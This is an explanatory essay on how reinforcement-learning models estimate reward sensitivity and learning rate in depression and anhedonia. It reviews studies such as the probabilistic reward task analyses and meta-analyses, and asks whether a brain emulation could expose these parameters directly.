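# Reading Computational Measures of Anhedonia from Inside a Brain Emulation

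## Anhedonia, reward-learning models and brain emulation

Anhedonia is reduced pleasure in, or reduced response to, things that are normally rewarding. It is a core symptom of depression, and clinicians mostly measure it by asking people about it. Computational psychiatry describes mental disorders with mathematical models of learning and choice. To study anhedonia, its researchers fit a learning model to the choices people make for small rewards, then compare the fitted parameters between depressed and healthy people. One parameter, reward sensitivity, is how much a learner values a reward of a given size. Another, the learning rate, is the fraction of the gap between expected and actual reward by which the learner adjusts its expectations.

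Both numbers are inferred from behaviour. A brain emulation is a simulation meant to reproduce a brain's behaviour by recreating its internal dynamics at some level of detail. Every quantity in it is stored in computer memory and can be inspected, so it might allow a more direct measurement. If someone emulated the brain of a depressed animal or person, could they find the variables that make reward matter less and treat them as signs of low mood? No published study appears to have done this, so any answer has to combine what researchers know about reward in living people and animals with what an emulation would contain by definition.

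### Liking, wanting and learning

The DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, defines anhedonia as "markedly diminished interest or pleasure" in almost all activities, for most of the day and nearly every day. Either can diminish without the other, and *Characterizing anhedonia* (Borsini, Wallis and colleagues, 2020) divides the symptom further into deficits in liking, wanting and reward learning. Liking is the pleasure of a reward once it arrives, wanting is the motivation to pursue it, and reward learning is the use of past rewards and punishments to guide later behaviour. Someone might enjoy dinner with friends as much as ever but never feel moved to arrange one. Someone else might go out often but fail to learn which evenings went well.

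Some evidence suggests that depression affects these components unequally. In *Blunted anticipation, but not consummation, of food rewards in depression*, Schulz, Klaus and colleagues (2026) asked 52 patients with major depression and 51 healthy people to rate snacks, first from visual cues and then with the food in front of them and in their mouths. When they saw only the cues, patients wanted the snacks less than healthy participants did, by about five points on a 100-point scale, but expected to like them just as much. Once the food was within reach, the gap in wanting closed, and patients still liked the snacks no less than healthy participants did. The initial difference in wanting was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), and the evidence for it in the patient group was weak in the team's Bayesian analysis. Their evidence against a loss of pleasure on tasting is somewhat stronger.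 The study tested only snacks, so the results may not apply to other rewards.

The psychologist Kent Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, puts 'liking' and 'wanting' in quotation marks when he means the underlying brain processes, which he thinks can occur with or without the matching conscious feelings. He cites an experiment in which thirsty volunteers saw happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them. Those who saw happy faces poured and drank more of a fruit drink and would pay more for it, but their ratings of their own mood did not change. If Berridge is right, a quantity that governs 'wanting' could change inside a brain, emulated or not, without a change in conscious feeling.

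An expert meeting in January 2026 concluded that anhedonia is not a single construct and is unlikely to have a single mechanism. The resulting report, *Research agenda to advance anhedonia assessment, understanding and treatment* (Penninx, Kas and colleagues, 2026), recommends that researchers replace the generic label with specific processes such as reward anticipation, reward learning and willingness to exert effort. An emulation would therefore probably contain several candidate variables for anhedonia, and these may not change together.

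### The basic learning model

The model that most of this work builds on is short. Huys, Pizzagalli and colleagues (2013), in *Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning*, set it out for a learner who faces the same option again and again and sometimes gets a reward of fixed size. On trial t, the outcome r is 1 if the reward comes and 0 if it does not. Q is the reward the learner expects beforehand. Reward sensitivity, ρ, converts the external reward into its worth for this learner. The first equation gives the reward prediction error δ, the reward received, as the learner values it, minus the reward expected:

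δ = ρr − Q

The second equation uses that error to correct the expectation, with the learning rate ε (a number between 0 and 1) deciding how much of the error counts:

new Q = Q + εδ

If a learner with ρ = 1, Q = 0.4 and ε = 0.2 receives a reward, the prediction error is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Multiplying this by ε gives 0.12, so the expectation rises from 0.4 to 0.52. Without the reward, the error would be −0.4 and the expectation would fall to 0.32.

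Halving ρ to 0.5 reduces the error from the same reward to only 0.1, which raises Q to 0.42. Halving ε instead, with ρ still at 1, raises Q to 0.46. Either change reduces the effect of a single reward, but their effects differ over many trials, because ρ sets the level at which Q settles and ε sets how fast it gets there. If the option gives a reward half the time, Q settles at about 0.5 on average when ρ = 1, whatever the learning rate, and at about 0.25 when ρ = 0.5.

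The learning rate also determines how quickly past outcomes lose their influence. With ε = 0.9, the latest outcome has a weight of 0.9 in the current expectation and the one before it has 0.09, so older outcomes have almost no effect. With ε = 0.2, the weights are 0.2, 0.16, 0.128 and so on, so the expectation is an average over many past outcomes.

In some accounts of depression, the brain computes the prediction error δ correctly but passes on a weakened copy. Modelling this means multiplying δ by a prediction-error gain before it changes Q. Since δ is already multiplied by the learning rate ε, a gain of one half has exactly the same effect as halving ε.

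Expectations still have to turn into choices. The usual rule, which modellers call softmax, gives the probability of choosing option A over option B as

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q_A − Q_B)))

where β, the inverse temperature, measures how consistently the learner picks the option it values more. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, describe its range: at β = 0 choices are completely random, and as β goes to infinity the learner always takes the better option. If Q_A is 0.52 and Q_B is 0.40, a learner with β = 5 chooses A about 65% of the time, and one with β = 20 about 92%.

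Halving ρ halves every Q, as long as the starting expectations are zero or shrink in proportion. The choice rule multiplies the difference between the Qs by β, so halving β instead leads to the same choices. Huys and colleagues point out that in their model β can stand in exactly for ρ. A person to whom rewards mean little can therefore leave the same record as a person who values them but chooses haphazardly, and fitting the model more skillfully to patients' choices on that task won't separate them. Much of the appeal of looking inside the brain is that the two people may well differ there. Huys and colleagues mention proposals that β depends on noradrenaline, while reward learning is usually associated with dopamine.

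A low ρ does not prove low pleasure. Huys and colleagues call ρ possibly the closest behavioural equivalent to the pleasure of consuming a reward, but they estimate it from how strongly past rewards influence later choices, so they place it within the behavioural definition of 'wanting'. They suggest that a low ρ may reflect how liking feeds into wanting, with the reward making less of an impression when it arrives. The snack ratings do not fit that suggestion well, since the depressed patients liked the food as much as anyone. Both results could still hold, because food ratings and choices for money are different measurements.

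### Parameters, variables and the brain

In the model, Q and δ are variables, which take a new value on every trial. The other three symbols, ρ, ε and β, are parameters, which are constants that the modeller sets or estimates. Lockwood and Klein-Flügge (2020), in *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour*, distinguish parameters from variables by the fact that a fitted parameter is a single number for a whole experimental session.

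The modeller chooses to hold the learning rate constant. Huys and colleagues themselves suggest that a real learner's effective learning rate may change with experience and with its belief about how stable the world is. If so, the fitted ε is an average of a rate that changed throughout the session, and an observer examining the brain directly would find no fixed quantity that matches it.

A drug's half-life is a constant in the pharmacologist's equation and predicts blood levels well, but no organ stores it. It results from what the liver and kidneys do and from how the drug spreads through the body. Reward sensitivity could likewise be a compact description of what many synapses, cell types and chemical signals jointly produce, or it could correspond to something fairly local. The equations don't show which of these is true.

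Variables have the same problem, though it is less severe for δ. Huys and colleagues cite evidence that brief bursts of activity in dopamine neurons are roughly proportional to δ, so a researcher has at least one place to look for it. Wilson and Collins describe hidden variables in general as ones "the theory assumes" matter for the brain's computations. Some models aim only to summarise behaviour, and the success of such a model is weak evidence that its terms correspond to anything in the brain.

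A good fit does not show that a model's parameter values are accurate. Nassar and Gold (2013), in *A Healthy Fear of the Unknown*, fitted common learning models to simulated choices generated by a known process. Models that left out part of that process could still pass the standard tests of fit while giving biased values for the parameters they did include. Someone who searched an emulation for the counterpart of such a value would be looking for the wrong number.

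### What an emulation gives access to

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave the standard account of brain emulation in a 2008 roadmap for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They distinguish a simulation, which mimics a system's outward results, from an emulation, which mimics its internal causal dynamics at a suitable level of description. In their formal definition, a system has a state x that changes under inputs I by the rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and it produces outputs from that state. A second system simulates the first if the same inputs lead to the same outputs, within a tolerance. It emulates the first only if it also follows the same rule f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

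The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* defines an emulation, roughly, as an artificial system that reproduces all relevant behaviours of another "by recreating the internal dynamics at some level of detail". The foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, published it in reply to claims about a fly demonstration in March 2026. It stresses that an emulation's purpose determines which behaviours are relevant and which details the builders may replace. It also insists on checking internal states, because a lookup table or simple script could produce the same outward behaviour.

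How well an emulation reproduces depression depends heavily on its level of detail. *Can software suffer?* (2014) quotes Sandberg as saying that the higher functions of an emulation "supervene" on its lower ones, meaning that the low-level facts determine the high-level facts. So if the cause of a patient's weak response to reward lies at a level that the emulation copies, the emulation should respond weakly too. If the cause is a change in receptor sensitivity and the builders copied only the wiring, the symptom may be missing. The emulation must also be of that patient, because a generic brain would not have any particular person's depression. Sandberg and Bostrom list emulating an individual brain as a separate and later achievement than emulating a generic brain of the right species.

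If all of this has gone well, the researcher has the complete state of the emulated brain at every moment, which might mean the voltage of each neuron and the strength of each synapse. None of these values is labeled Q or ρ. A program that runs the learning model itself, by contrast, has a readable line that sets ε to 0.2. To get an expectation out of an emulation, the researcher needs a further function that takes the whole state and returns one number, and the emulation works whether or not anyone knows that function.

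Sandberg and Bostrom regard this as an advantage. Their working hypothesis is that builders need to know the brain's low-level details and the local rules by which its states change, but need rather little understanding of what the whole brain is doing. They think it entirely possible to know every component and interaction without understanding how these produce intelligence or consciousness. They add that builders still need some theory to decide which data are relevant, and some grasp of higher functions to test the result. If they are right, it may be possible to build an emulation without a complete science of the brain, but its builders would not necessarily be able to explain its moods.

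Access to an emulation's neurons may not be enough to explain a weak response to reward, even when the researcher knows what those neurons encode. Suppose the researcher has found the dopamine neurons, knows that their bursts follow δ, and reads a burst of 0.4 where a healthy brain in the same situation gives 0.6. In the learning equations, at least three differences could produce this result. ρ could have dropped to 0.8 while Q is still 0.4. Alternatively, ρ could be 1 and Q 0.6, in which case the animal merely expected more and nothing is wrong with it. Or ρ and Q could both be normal, with a gain of two thirds shrinking the error before it appears in the burst. Measuring the burst more precisely would not distinguish between these explanations. The researcher would have to find where the brain stores its expectation, or vary the reward and the expectation separately and measure how the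 burst changes. An emulation can be restarted from the same saved state for every test, whereas a living patient never returns to exactly the same state.

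## Estimating reward sensitivity and learning rate from choices

### Anhedonia as a smaller reward

Huys, Vogelstein and Dayan, in *Psychiatry* (2008), treated anhedonia as a reduction in effective reward size, meaning that a person with anhedonia chooses as if every reward were smaller than it is. They believed this was the first attempt to apply such a model to major depression, and tested it on 15 patients and 17 healthy people.

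Each participant chose 300 times between two stacks of cards. Each card either paid or did not, and each stack's chance of winning drifted during the session, so participants had to keep learning. The team fitted the basic learning rule with two free parameters, the learning rate ε and a multiplier β in the choice rule. Changing β has the same effect in this model as changing the size of the reward, so they interpreted β as reward size.

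To find out whether this number had anything to do with anhedonia, they let it depend on each person's score, A, on four anhedonia questions from the Beck Depression Inventory, a standard questionnaire. They included age because the patients were older:

β = θA + c × age + constant

If people with more anhedonia care less about rewards, θ should be negative, and it was. The same equation for ε gave no evidence that the learning rate varied with anhedonia. The team thought this counted against simple inattention as the explanation, because distracted participants might also learn at a different rate.

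Participants also played imaginary slot machines in a task designed to measure helplessness, which the team modelled as a prior belief that actions have unpredictable results. Depressed participants were more likely than healthy ones to stay with a machine that had just paid badly and to leave one that had paid well. In simulations of this task, the estimates of helplessness and reward size were correlated. The team removed the correlation by estimating β from the cards first and using that estimate for the slot machines. A second task can therefore help separate two parameters that are hard to distinguish with one task, as long as one of them is the same in both.

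For ethical reasons, the team could not pay the patients, while healthy participants could win up to $50. This difference is a problem for a study of how much people care about rewards, although the results were the same when the team analysed the patients alone. The team also compared the patients only with healthy people, so they could not say whether the effect was specific to depression.

### The probabilistic reward task

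Much of the later evidence comes from a different test, the probabilistic reward task. *Toward an Objective Characterization of an Anhedonic Phenotype* (Pizzagalli, Jahn and O'Shea, 2005) introduced it as a behavioural measure of anhedonia. On each trial the participant sees a cross for half a second, then a cartoon face without a mouth for another half second. A mouth either 13 mm or 11.5 mm long then appears on the face for a tenth of a second, and the participant presses one key for long and another for short. Each length appears 50 times in a block of 100 trials, and the standard version has three blocks.

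The experimenters make one mouth "rich" and the other "lean" without telling the participant. In the version that Huys and colleagues describe, correct answers earn a small sum of money 75% of the time for the rich mouth and 30% of the time for the lean one. Participants lose nothing for wrong answers and get no feedback on trials without a reward, so they cannot tell an error from an unrewarded correct answer.

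Someone who could not tell the mouths apart would do best to press the rich key every time. Half of those presses would be correct and three quarters of the correct ones would pay, for an average of 0.375 rewards per trial. Pressing the lean key every time would bring only 0.15. Most people do come to favour the rich key, and researchers measure how strongly with a quantity called response bias:

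response bias = ½ log [(rich correct × lean incorrect) / (rich incorrect × lean correct)]

Suppose one participant correctly identifies 40 of the 50 rich mouths and 40 of the 50 lean ones. The ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so there is no bias. Another participant also answers 80 trials correctly, but gets 45 of the rich mouths right and only 35 of the lean ones. The ratio is now (45 × 15) / (5 × 35), or about 3.86, which gives a bias of about 0.29 with base-10 logarithms. In practice, researchers add 0.5 to each count to avoid dividing by zero when a score is perfect. This changes the result only slightly.

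In healthy people the bias typically grows over the blocks, and researchers have often taken a weak bias as a sign of anhedonia, but it can have other causes. Dillon, Belleau and colleagues (2024), in *Using Drift Diffusion and RL Models to Disentangle Effects of Depression*, gave the task to depressed adults and found that total earnings were unrelated to response bias (r = −0.02 in the first session). Earnings depended much more on how well participants could tell the mouths apart. Someone who can do this easily has little need to guess, so they might show no bias and still earn more than someone with a strong one.

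Response bias also does not distinguish reward sensitivity from learning rate. When Huys and colleagues simulated the task, lowering either one reduced the growth of the bias. They had to model every choice to tell the two apart.

The task does not depend on language. Kangas, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) adapted it for rodents in *Empirical validation of a touchscreen probabilistic reward task in rats*, so researchers could in principle give a version to an emulated animal as well as a living one.

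### The "Belief" model

Because the mouth appears so briefly, participants are often unsure which one they saw. In their 2013 analysis, Huys and colleagues built this uncertainty into a model they called "Belief". The model has four expectations, one for each pairing of a key with a mouth. After each response, the expectation for the pair that occurred changes by the usual rule, new Q = Q + ε(ρr − Q). Before each response, both keys receive a weight W:

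W(key) = γI + ζQ(key, mouth shown) + (1 − ζ)Q(key, other mouth)

The term I is 1 for the key that matches the mouth shown and 0 for the other key, so γ measures how strongly the participant follows the instructions. The parameter ζ, between 0 and 1, is the participant's average confidence about which mouth appeared. The softmax rule, with β fixed at 1, converts the difference between the two weights into the probability of pressing each key.

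For a participant with γ = 1, ζ = 0.5 and ρ = 2 whose expectations have settled, the rich key is worth 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 after the rich mouth, and the lean key is worth 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 after the lean mouth. The two wrong pairings are never rewarded, so they are worth 0. When the rich mouth appears, the rich key has a weight of 1 + 0.75 = 1.75 and the lean key 0.3, and the participant answers correctly 81% of the time. When the lean mouth appears, the lean key has a weight of 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 and the rich key 0.75, and accuracy drops to 63%. If ρ is 1 instead, accuracy is 77% for the rich mouth and 68% for the lean mouth. The gap narrows because the participant's choices depend less on reward.

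The team compared "Belief" with three other models. "Stimulus-action" fixes ζ at 1, so the participant always uses the expectations for the mouth that was actually shown. "Action" fixes ζ at 0.5, so the participant's expectations depend only on the keys. "Punishment" adds a parameter that lets a missing reward count as a penalty. "Belief" explained the data best, "Action" was a distant second, and the other two did much worse.

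The fitted values of ζ averaged 0.53, close to the 0.5 of the "Action" model. The typical participant had therefore mostly learned that one key paid better than the other, and connected the rewards only weakly with the mouths. The fitted γ correlated strongly with overall accuracy (r = 0.93), so it could account for differences in eyesight and attention that would otherwise have had more effect on the estimates of ρ and ε.

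"Belief" makes the strange assumption that participants are unsure which mouth they saw when they choose, yet update the expectation for the correct mouth when they learn from the outcome. Huys and colleagues adopted this as a simplification.

### Fitting the model and comparing explanations

A participant in this task makes about 300 choices, many of which depend more on eyesight than on reward, so each person provides little information for estimating five parameters. Huys and colleagues therefore fitted all the participants together, assuming that each person's parameters come from a group distribution whose mean and spread they also estimated from the data. Their algorithm estimates each person's parameters using the current group distribution, then updates the distribution using those estimates, and repeats until the values settle.

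This hierarchical method most affects the estimates for people whose choices are uninformative. If ρ = 1 and ρ = 4 fit someone's choices about equally well, and most of the group lies near 2, the estimate will end up near 2. This makes extreme estimates rarer, but it also means that such a person's estimate depends a good deal on everyone else's choices.

The team compared models using the integrated Bayesian information criterion. For each model, they drew many sets of parameter values from the fitted group distribution, calculated the average probability of each person's choices across those sets, and applied a penalty for complexity. They used the average rather than the best fit because a model with more parameters can nearly always be tuned to fit better. A model that fits well only at a few finely tuned settings therefore scores badly. Lower scores are better, and a difference of 10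 or more usually counts as strong evidence.

They used the same method to test how two groups differ. One version of the model let only the distribution of ρ differ between the groups, and another let only the distribution of ε differ. The Bayes factor, which is the ratio of the probabilities that the two versions assign to the data, shows which parameter better explains the difference between the groups.

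### What the six datasets showed

The data came from six earlier studies with 313 participants, who completed 392 sessions in total. Most volunteers in the stress study took part twice.

| Comparison | Participants |
|---|---|
| Healthy volunteers with high or low depression scores | 57 |
| Patients with current major depression and healthy controls | 48 |
| Currently healthy people with and without past depression | 85 |
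| Patients with bipolar disorder in a normal mood, compared with the controls above | 19 |
| Healthy volunteers on pramipexole or placebo | 24 |
| Healthy volunteers with and without the threat of an electric shock | 80 |

The "Belief" model predicted choices better than chance in 329 of the 392 sessions. Of the 63 failures, 58 came from the stress study, which used mouths that were harder to tell apart.

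The main result is that, among the 255 participants with a full set of questionnaires, those who scored higher on the anhedonic depression scale of the Mood and Anxiety Symptom Questionnaire had lower reward sensitivity (p = 0.005 after correction for eight comparisons). Scores on this scale showed no such relationship with learning rate. The anhedonia questions of the Beck inventory, which had produced the 2008 result, were not significantly related to either parameter this time.

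The team also checked whether the fitting method could have created the result. They simulated the full set of sessions 70 times from the fitted model, re-estimated the parameters from the simulated choices, and repeated the regression. The median p-value was 0.04 for the link between anhedonic depression and ρ, and 0.71 for the link with ε. So the method tended to recover the link with ρ without creating one with ε. But a median of 0.04 means that a repeat of the study with several hundred sessions would quite often miss the usual 0.05 threshold, even if the model were exactly right.

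Comparisons between groups gave a similar result. A difference in ρ explained the contrast between depressed patients and controls much better than a difference in ε did, and the same was true of the contrast between participants in the highest and lowest fifths of anhedonic depression scores. The evidence for lower ρ was weak in people with past depression and in people with bipolar disorder who were in a normal mood. Huys and colleagues took this to mean that the parameters reflect a person's current state more than a lasting trait. The weak evidence gives little support for that conclusion, particularly since it leans towards lower ρ in both groups.

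Pramipexole, a Parkinson's drug that stimulates certain dopamine receptors, had the opposite profile. Participants took a single low dose of 0.5 mg. Researchers think this dose mainly activates receptors through which dopamine neurons inhibit their own activity, so an unexpected reward triggers a smaller burst of dopamine. If those bursts carry the prediction error, the drug should weaken learning without changing how much the reward is worth. The model comparison favoured a lower ε over a lower ρ, but it used data from only 24 people.

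The threat of a shock favoured neither parameter over the other, and the team thought it most likely affected both.

However, the team found no strong evidence that any two groups differed in either parameter. When they compared the split models with the original "Belief" model, which ignores group membership, no Bayes factor was higher than 3. For depression, the Bayes factor in favour of ρ over ε was at least 20. If the ρ version was at most 3 times as well supported as the version with no difference, the ε version must have been less than a sixth as well supported as that version. The preference for ρ is therefore strong mainly because the ε version was poorly supported.

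Huys and colleagues reply that their penalty for complexity may be too severe for such small groups, and that comparing ρ directly with ε is the best test of their question. This is reasonable if one already accepts that depressed people respond less to reward and wants to know why, but it does not help someone who doubts that the groups differ. The questionnaire result is better evidence for a link between anhedonia and ρ because it uses more data and does not have this problem.

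### Why reward sensitivity and learning rate are hard to separate

Across participants, the estimates of ρ and ε had a correlation of −0.41: people with high reward sensitivity tended to have low learning rates. Part of this comes from the fitting, because a rise in one parameter can make up for a fall in the other. The reason is visible in the learning rule. If an option pays on every trial and Q starts at zero, then after n trials

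Q = ρ(1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ)

As long as nε is small, (1 − ε)ⁿ is close to 1 − nε, so Q is close to nερ. Choices early in learning therefore depend almost entirely on the product ερ. The two parameters become easier to separate only as Q approaches its final level, ρ.

One learner might have ρ = 2 and ε = 0.10, and another ρ = 4 and ε = 0.039. The second values the reward twice as much but learns at well under half the speed. After ten rewards in a row, Q is 1.30 for the first learner and 1.31 for the second. If the alternative has a value of zero and β = 1, both choose the rewarded option about 79% of the time. After fifty rewards, Q is 1.99 for the first and 3.45 for the second, so the first chooses that option about 88% of the time and the second about 97%.

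Chance could easily hide even that difference in one person. In twenty choices at this stage, the first learner would pick the better option between 17 and 18 times on average, and the second between 19 and 20 times. Real rewards also arrive irregularly, which makes Q fluctuate and its final level harder to see. The analysis therefore needed hundreds of sessions, and its results are more trustworthy for groups than for individuals.

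A task in which the rewards change can help separate the two parameters. Suppose that after the first ten rewards the option stops giving rewards. Each further choice of it now reduces Q by the fraction ε, so Q falls faster for the fast learner. After ten unrewarded choices, Q is about 0.45 for the fast learner and 0.88 for the slow one, and they choose the option about 61% and 71% of the time, although their records were almost identical before the change. The 2008 card game was somewhat like this because its chances of winning drifted, whereas the probabilistic reward task keeps the same schedule throughout. Huys and colleagues suggest that future studies may need tasks designed to separate the two parameters.

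### Prediction-error gain and learning rate

A gain on the prediction error has the same effect as a change in the learning rate, so no task can separate the two from choices alone. Pramipexole may therefore have weakened the error signal, as Huys and colleagues suppose, or it may have changed how readily the brain adjusts its expectations in response to a normal signal. They mention that acetylcholine, another chemical messenger, might influence the learning rate without changing the size of the error.

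The equivalence holds only when the gain applies to every prediction error. If it halved the errors that follow rewards but left the errors that follow missing rewards unchanged, the expectation for an option rewarded half the time, with ρ = 1, would settle at about 0.33 instead of 0.5. A drug that weakened only the dopamine bursts after unexpected rewards might have a similar effect. Fitting a model with a single learning rate would then tend to give a lower reward sensitivity, since ρ sets the final level. A low fitted ρ could therefore result from a fault in the error signal, even if the brain valued the reward normally.

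### Weak valuation and noisy choice

The learning rule also shows why β can stand in exactly for ρ. Divide every expectation by ρ and call the result q, so that Q = ρq. Dividing the learning rule by ρ gives

new q = q + ε(r − q)

Reward sensitivity has disappeared from the equation. If the starting expectations are zero, q depends only on the learning rate and on the rewards that actually arrived. Putting Q = ρq into the choice rule gives

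P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βρ(q_A − q_B)))

Only the product βρ affects the choice. A person with ρ = 3 and β = 2 behaves exactly like one with ρ = 1 and β = 6. When q differs by 0.2 between the options, both choose the better one about 77% of the time. A non-zero starting expectation would let the modeller separate ρ from β only if its value were known. In "Belief" the starting expectation is a free parameter, so it can change along with ρ and keep the choices the same.

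This is why "Belief" has no separate β. Fixing β at 1 makes it possible to estimate the other parameters, but ρ then reflects both how much the reward is worth to the person and how consistently they choose. The instruction term can partly separate the two. A true β would multiply the whole weight W, including γ, so someone who only pressed keys more randomly should have a lower fitted γ as well as a lower ρ. The separation is only partial because poor eyesight also lowers γ.

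Researchers emphasise different parameters when describing the problem in depression. Huys and colleagues locate it in how much a reward is worth to the patient. *Major Depression Impairs the Use of Reward Values for Decision-Making* instead describes patients who have trouble basing decisions on their own estimates of value, a problem closer to a low β. Both accounts could fit the same reduced effect of reward on choice.

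Dillon and colleagues found that the preference for the rich key was strongest when people answered quickly, which "Belief" cannot explain because it does not model response times. When they fitted "Belief" to their own data, it reproduced the growth of the bias but underestimated how well people could tell the mouths apart, and its estimates of ρ and ε were not very consistent even within a session. They had more success with a drift diffusion model, in which evidence builds up over a fraction of a second until it reaches one of two boundaries, each corresponding to an answer. A bias towards the rich key means that the process starts closer to the rich boundary. This explains why the bias is strongest in fast responses, but their version did not include learning, so it could not show how the bias develops.

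Cheng, Moser and colleagues (2025) combined the two approaches in *Reinforcement Learning and Decision Making in Depression in Adolescents and Young Adults*. In their model, people learn a value for each key. The difference between the values moves the starting point towards the better key and changes how quickly evidence builds up, with a separate multiplier for each effect. Another parameter covers the basic speed at which the person gathers evidence about the mouth, so researchers can distinguish poor eyesight or concentration from caring little about money.

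The ambiguity remains in a weaker form. In the new model, every reward counts as 1, so if a person valued rewards half as much as usual, both multipliers would be halved. If a person valued rewards normally but had trouble using those values to prepare a response, only the multiplier for the starting point would be lower. Cheng and colleagues found that only the starting-point multiplier was significantly lower in depressed participants. This fits the second explanation slightly better, but the other multiplier was harder to estimate, so a reduction in it could have gone unnoticed.

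Higher reward sensitivity (ρ), a higher inverse temperature (β) and slower forgetting of learned values would all have the same effect on choices, so researchers need to measure something other than behaviour to tell them apart. *Pramipexole Enhances Reward Learning by Preserving Value Estimates* describes an experiment that used a two-week course of the drug instead of a single low dose, with brain scans to look for signs of expectation and prediction error. In the learning equations, a higher ρ increases both the expectation and the error when a reward arrives. A higher β changes neither. Slower forgetting increases the expectation and so reduces the error after a reward. The scans showed a stronger response during expectation and a weaker response to prediction errors, in different parts of the frontal cortex, and the researchers concluded that the drug slows forgetting. An emulation would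 allow the same comparison using the activity of individual neurons instead of blood flow, if the researcher knew which neurons carried the expectation and which carried the error.

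## Whether the estimated parameters track depression and anhedonia

Huys and colleagues found their link between anhedonia and reward sensitivity (ρ) with a single task. If a low ρ is part of anhedonia, it should also appear in other tasks and other groups of people, and a person's estimate should stay similar from week to week unless their symptoms change. Later studies suggest that researchers can measure many of these parameters fairly well, but that the parameters are at most weakly related to symptoms.

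### Pooled studies of patients

*Reinforcement Learning in Patients with Mood and Anxiety Disorders vs Control Individuals* (Pike and Robinson, 2022) pooled 27 articles that fitted learning models to the choices of patients and healthy controls. The articles, which included the 2013 analysis by Huys and colleagues, covered 3,085 people, of whom 1,242 had depression, an anxiety disorder or both. The results therefore describe a mixed group of patients, not people with anhedonia in particular.

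Pike and Robinson began with a conventional meta-analysis. They took the difference between patients and controls in each article, divided it by the standard deviation, and averaged the results. The only clear difference was in inverse temperature (β), which was 0.215 standard deviations lower in patients. This gap is small. If both groups' values follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen patient would have a lower β than a randomly chosen control about 56% of the time.

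A lower β could mean that rewards mattered less to patients or, as Pike and Robinson mention, that they had trouble concentrating.

The articles used different tasks and models, and no parameter appeared in all 27. To make the results comparable, Pike and Robinson developed a second method based on simulation. They put each participant's parameter values into the model from the original article and used it to generate choices on the same five new tasks. They then fitted a common set of learning models to these simulated choices, averaged each parameter across the models with more weight on those that fitted better, and compared patients with controls. They did all this with four fitting methods and combined the results.

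In the table, positive numbers mean that the parameter was higher in patients.

| Parameter | Articles reporting it | Conventional analysis (95% interval) | Simulation analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse temperature | 19 | −0.215 (−0.354 to −0.077) | 0.003 |
| Single learning rate | 9 | 0.196 (−0.044 to 0.437) | 0.041 |
| Learning rate after rewards | 14 | −0.152 (−0.310 to 0.006) | −0.021 |
| Learning rate after punishments | 14 | −0.037 (−0.306 to 0.232) | 0.107 |

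The difference in inverse temperature disappeared, and patients now had a higher learning rate after punishments. A learner with separate rates can become pessimistic without valuing rewards any less. Suppose an option is equally likely to win or lose one point. A learner with equal rates comes to expect about 0 points on average, while one with a rate of 0.2 after wins and 0.3 after losses comes to expect a loss of about 0.2 points. Pike and Robinson tentatively suggest that how patients learn from outcomes may matter more than how much they like or dislike them.

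The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The published interval for the punishment result is narrow, from 0.107 to 0.108, but simulating more data can narrow an interval without adding any patients. The four fitting methods gave estimates from 0.050 to 0.234, which is a better indication of the uncertainty. In the conventional analysis, the results of individual studies ranged from −0.81 to 1.18 and nearly cancelled out. The simulation method also assumes that a person's parameters would stay the same in a task they never did, which Pike and Robinson themselves doubt is straightforwardly true.

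The simulation also doesn't show that patients value rewards normally. When Pike and Robinson checked their method, it was worse at recovering differences in sensitivity than other differences. The gap in inverse temperature also grew when they accounted for study quality.

### Five tasks in the same people

Four years later, a team including Pike and Robinson directly tested the assumptions behind this kind of work. In *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, Pike, Board and colleagues (2026) recruited 548 adults in the UK through an online platform. Each person did five tasks and filled in mental health questionnaires, and 115 repeated the session two weeks later. The team registered its main hypotheses in advance.

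In the bandit task, participants chose 200 times among four doors, whose chances of producing a gain or a loss drifted independently. In the explore task, they chose between two slot machines, each with either fixed or variable payoffs. The gamble task offered a choice between a certain amount and a 50/50 bet. In the effort task, participants could accept or reject an offer of points for sorting digits into odd and even. Harder offers required more switching between odd and even.

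The reward-bias task was a version of the probabilistic reward task. A cloud of moving dots indicated which of two slot machines was "plugged in", and participants could win a reward only by choosing that machine. The rich machine gave a reward 30% of the time and the lean one 10%. Unlike in the original task, the team told participants which machine was richer, so they did not have to learn it. This makes the study a less direct test of Huys and colleagues' findings, which concerned a bias that people acquired during the task.

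### Parameter recovery

For each task, Pike and colleagues fitted five models and kept the best one. They then simulated choices using the fitted parameter values, fitted the model again to the simulated choices, and correlated the new values with the old. Most correlations were above 0.75, which the team classed as excellent. The lowest was 0.459, for ρ in the reward-bias task.

A correlation of 0.459 means that differences in the true values account for only about a fifth of the variation in the recovered ones. This weakens any correlation between the recovered values and symptoms. If the true correlation between ρ and anhedonia were −0.3, a study using these estimates would find about −0.14 on average, even with a perfect measure of anhedonia.

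Reward sensitivity can be easier to recover in other tasks. In *Anhedonic Traits Do Not Impair Performance in a 3-Arm Bandit Task*, Ramaswamy, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) reported recovery correlations of 0.96 and 0.97 in their two groups of participants. Their task had 200 choices and gave feedback on every one, whereas the reward-bias task had 100 trials, only 40 of which could pay out. Good recovery is only a minimum requirement, though, because the test uses choices simulated from the model itself and can't show whether real people learn the way the model assumes.

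### Reliability from one session to the next

Researchers usually measure test-retest reliability with an intraclass correlation. It is 1 if everyone gets the same value twice, and close to 0 if a person's two values are no more alike than values from two different people. One version requires the two values to match, while another requires only that people keep their positions relative to each other, so it would still be 1 if everyone's ρ rose by the same amount.

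When Pike and colleagues fitted the two sessions separately, the average reliability was 0.426. It rose to 0.635 when they fitted both sessions in one model that estimates the correlation between them while allowing for the uncertainty in each person's values. The reward-bias task was again the exception, because three of its four parameters had an estimated reliability of zero with either method. This may be partly because participants already knew from the instructions which machine was better, so their choices would provide little information about the learning rate and starting expectation that the model still included.

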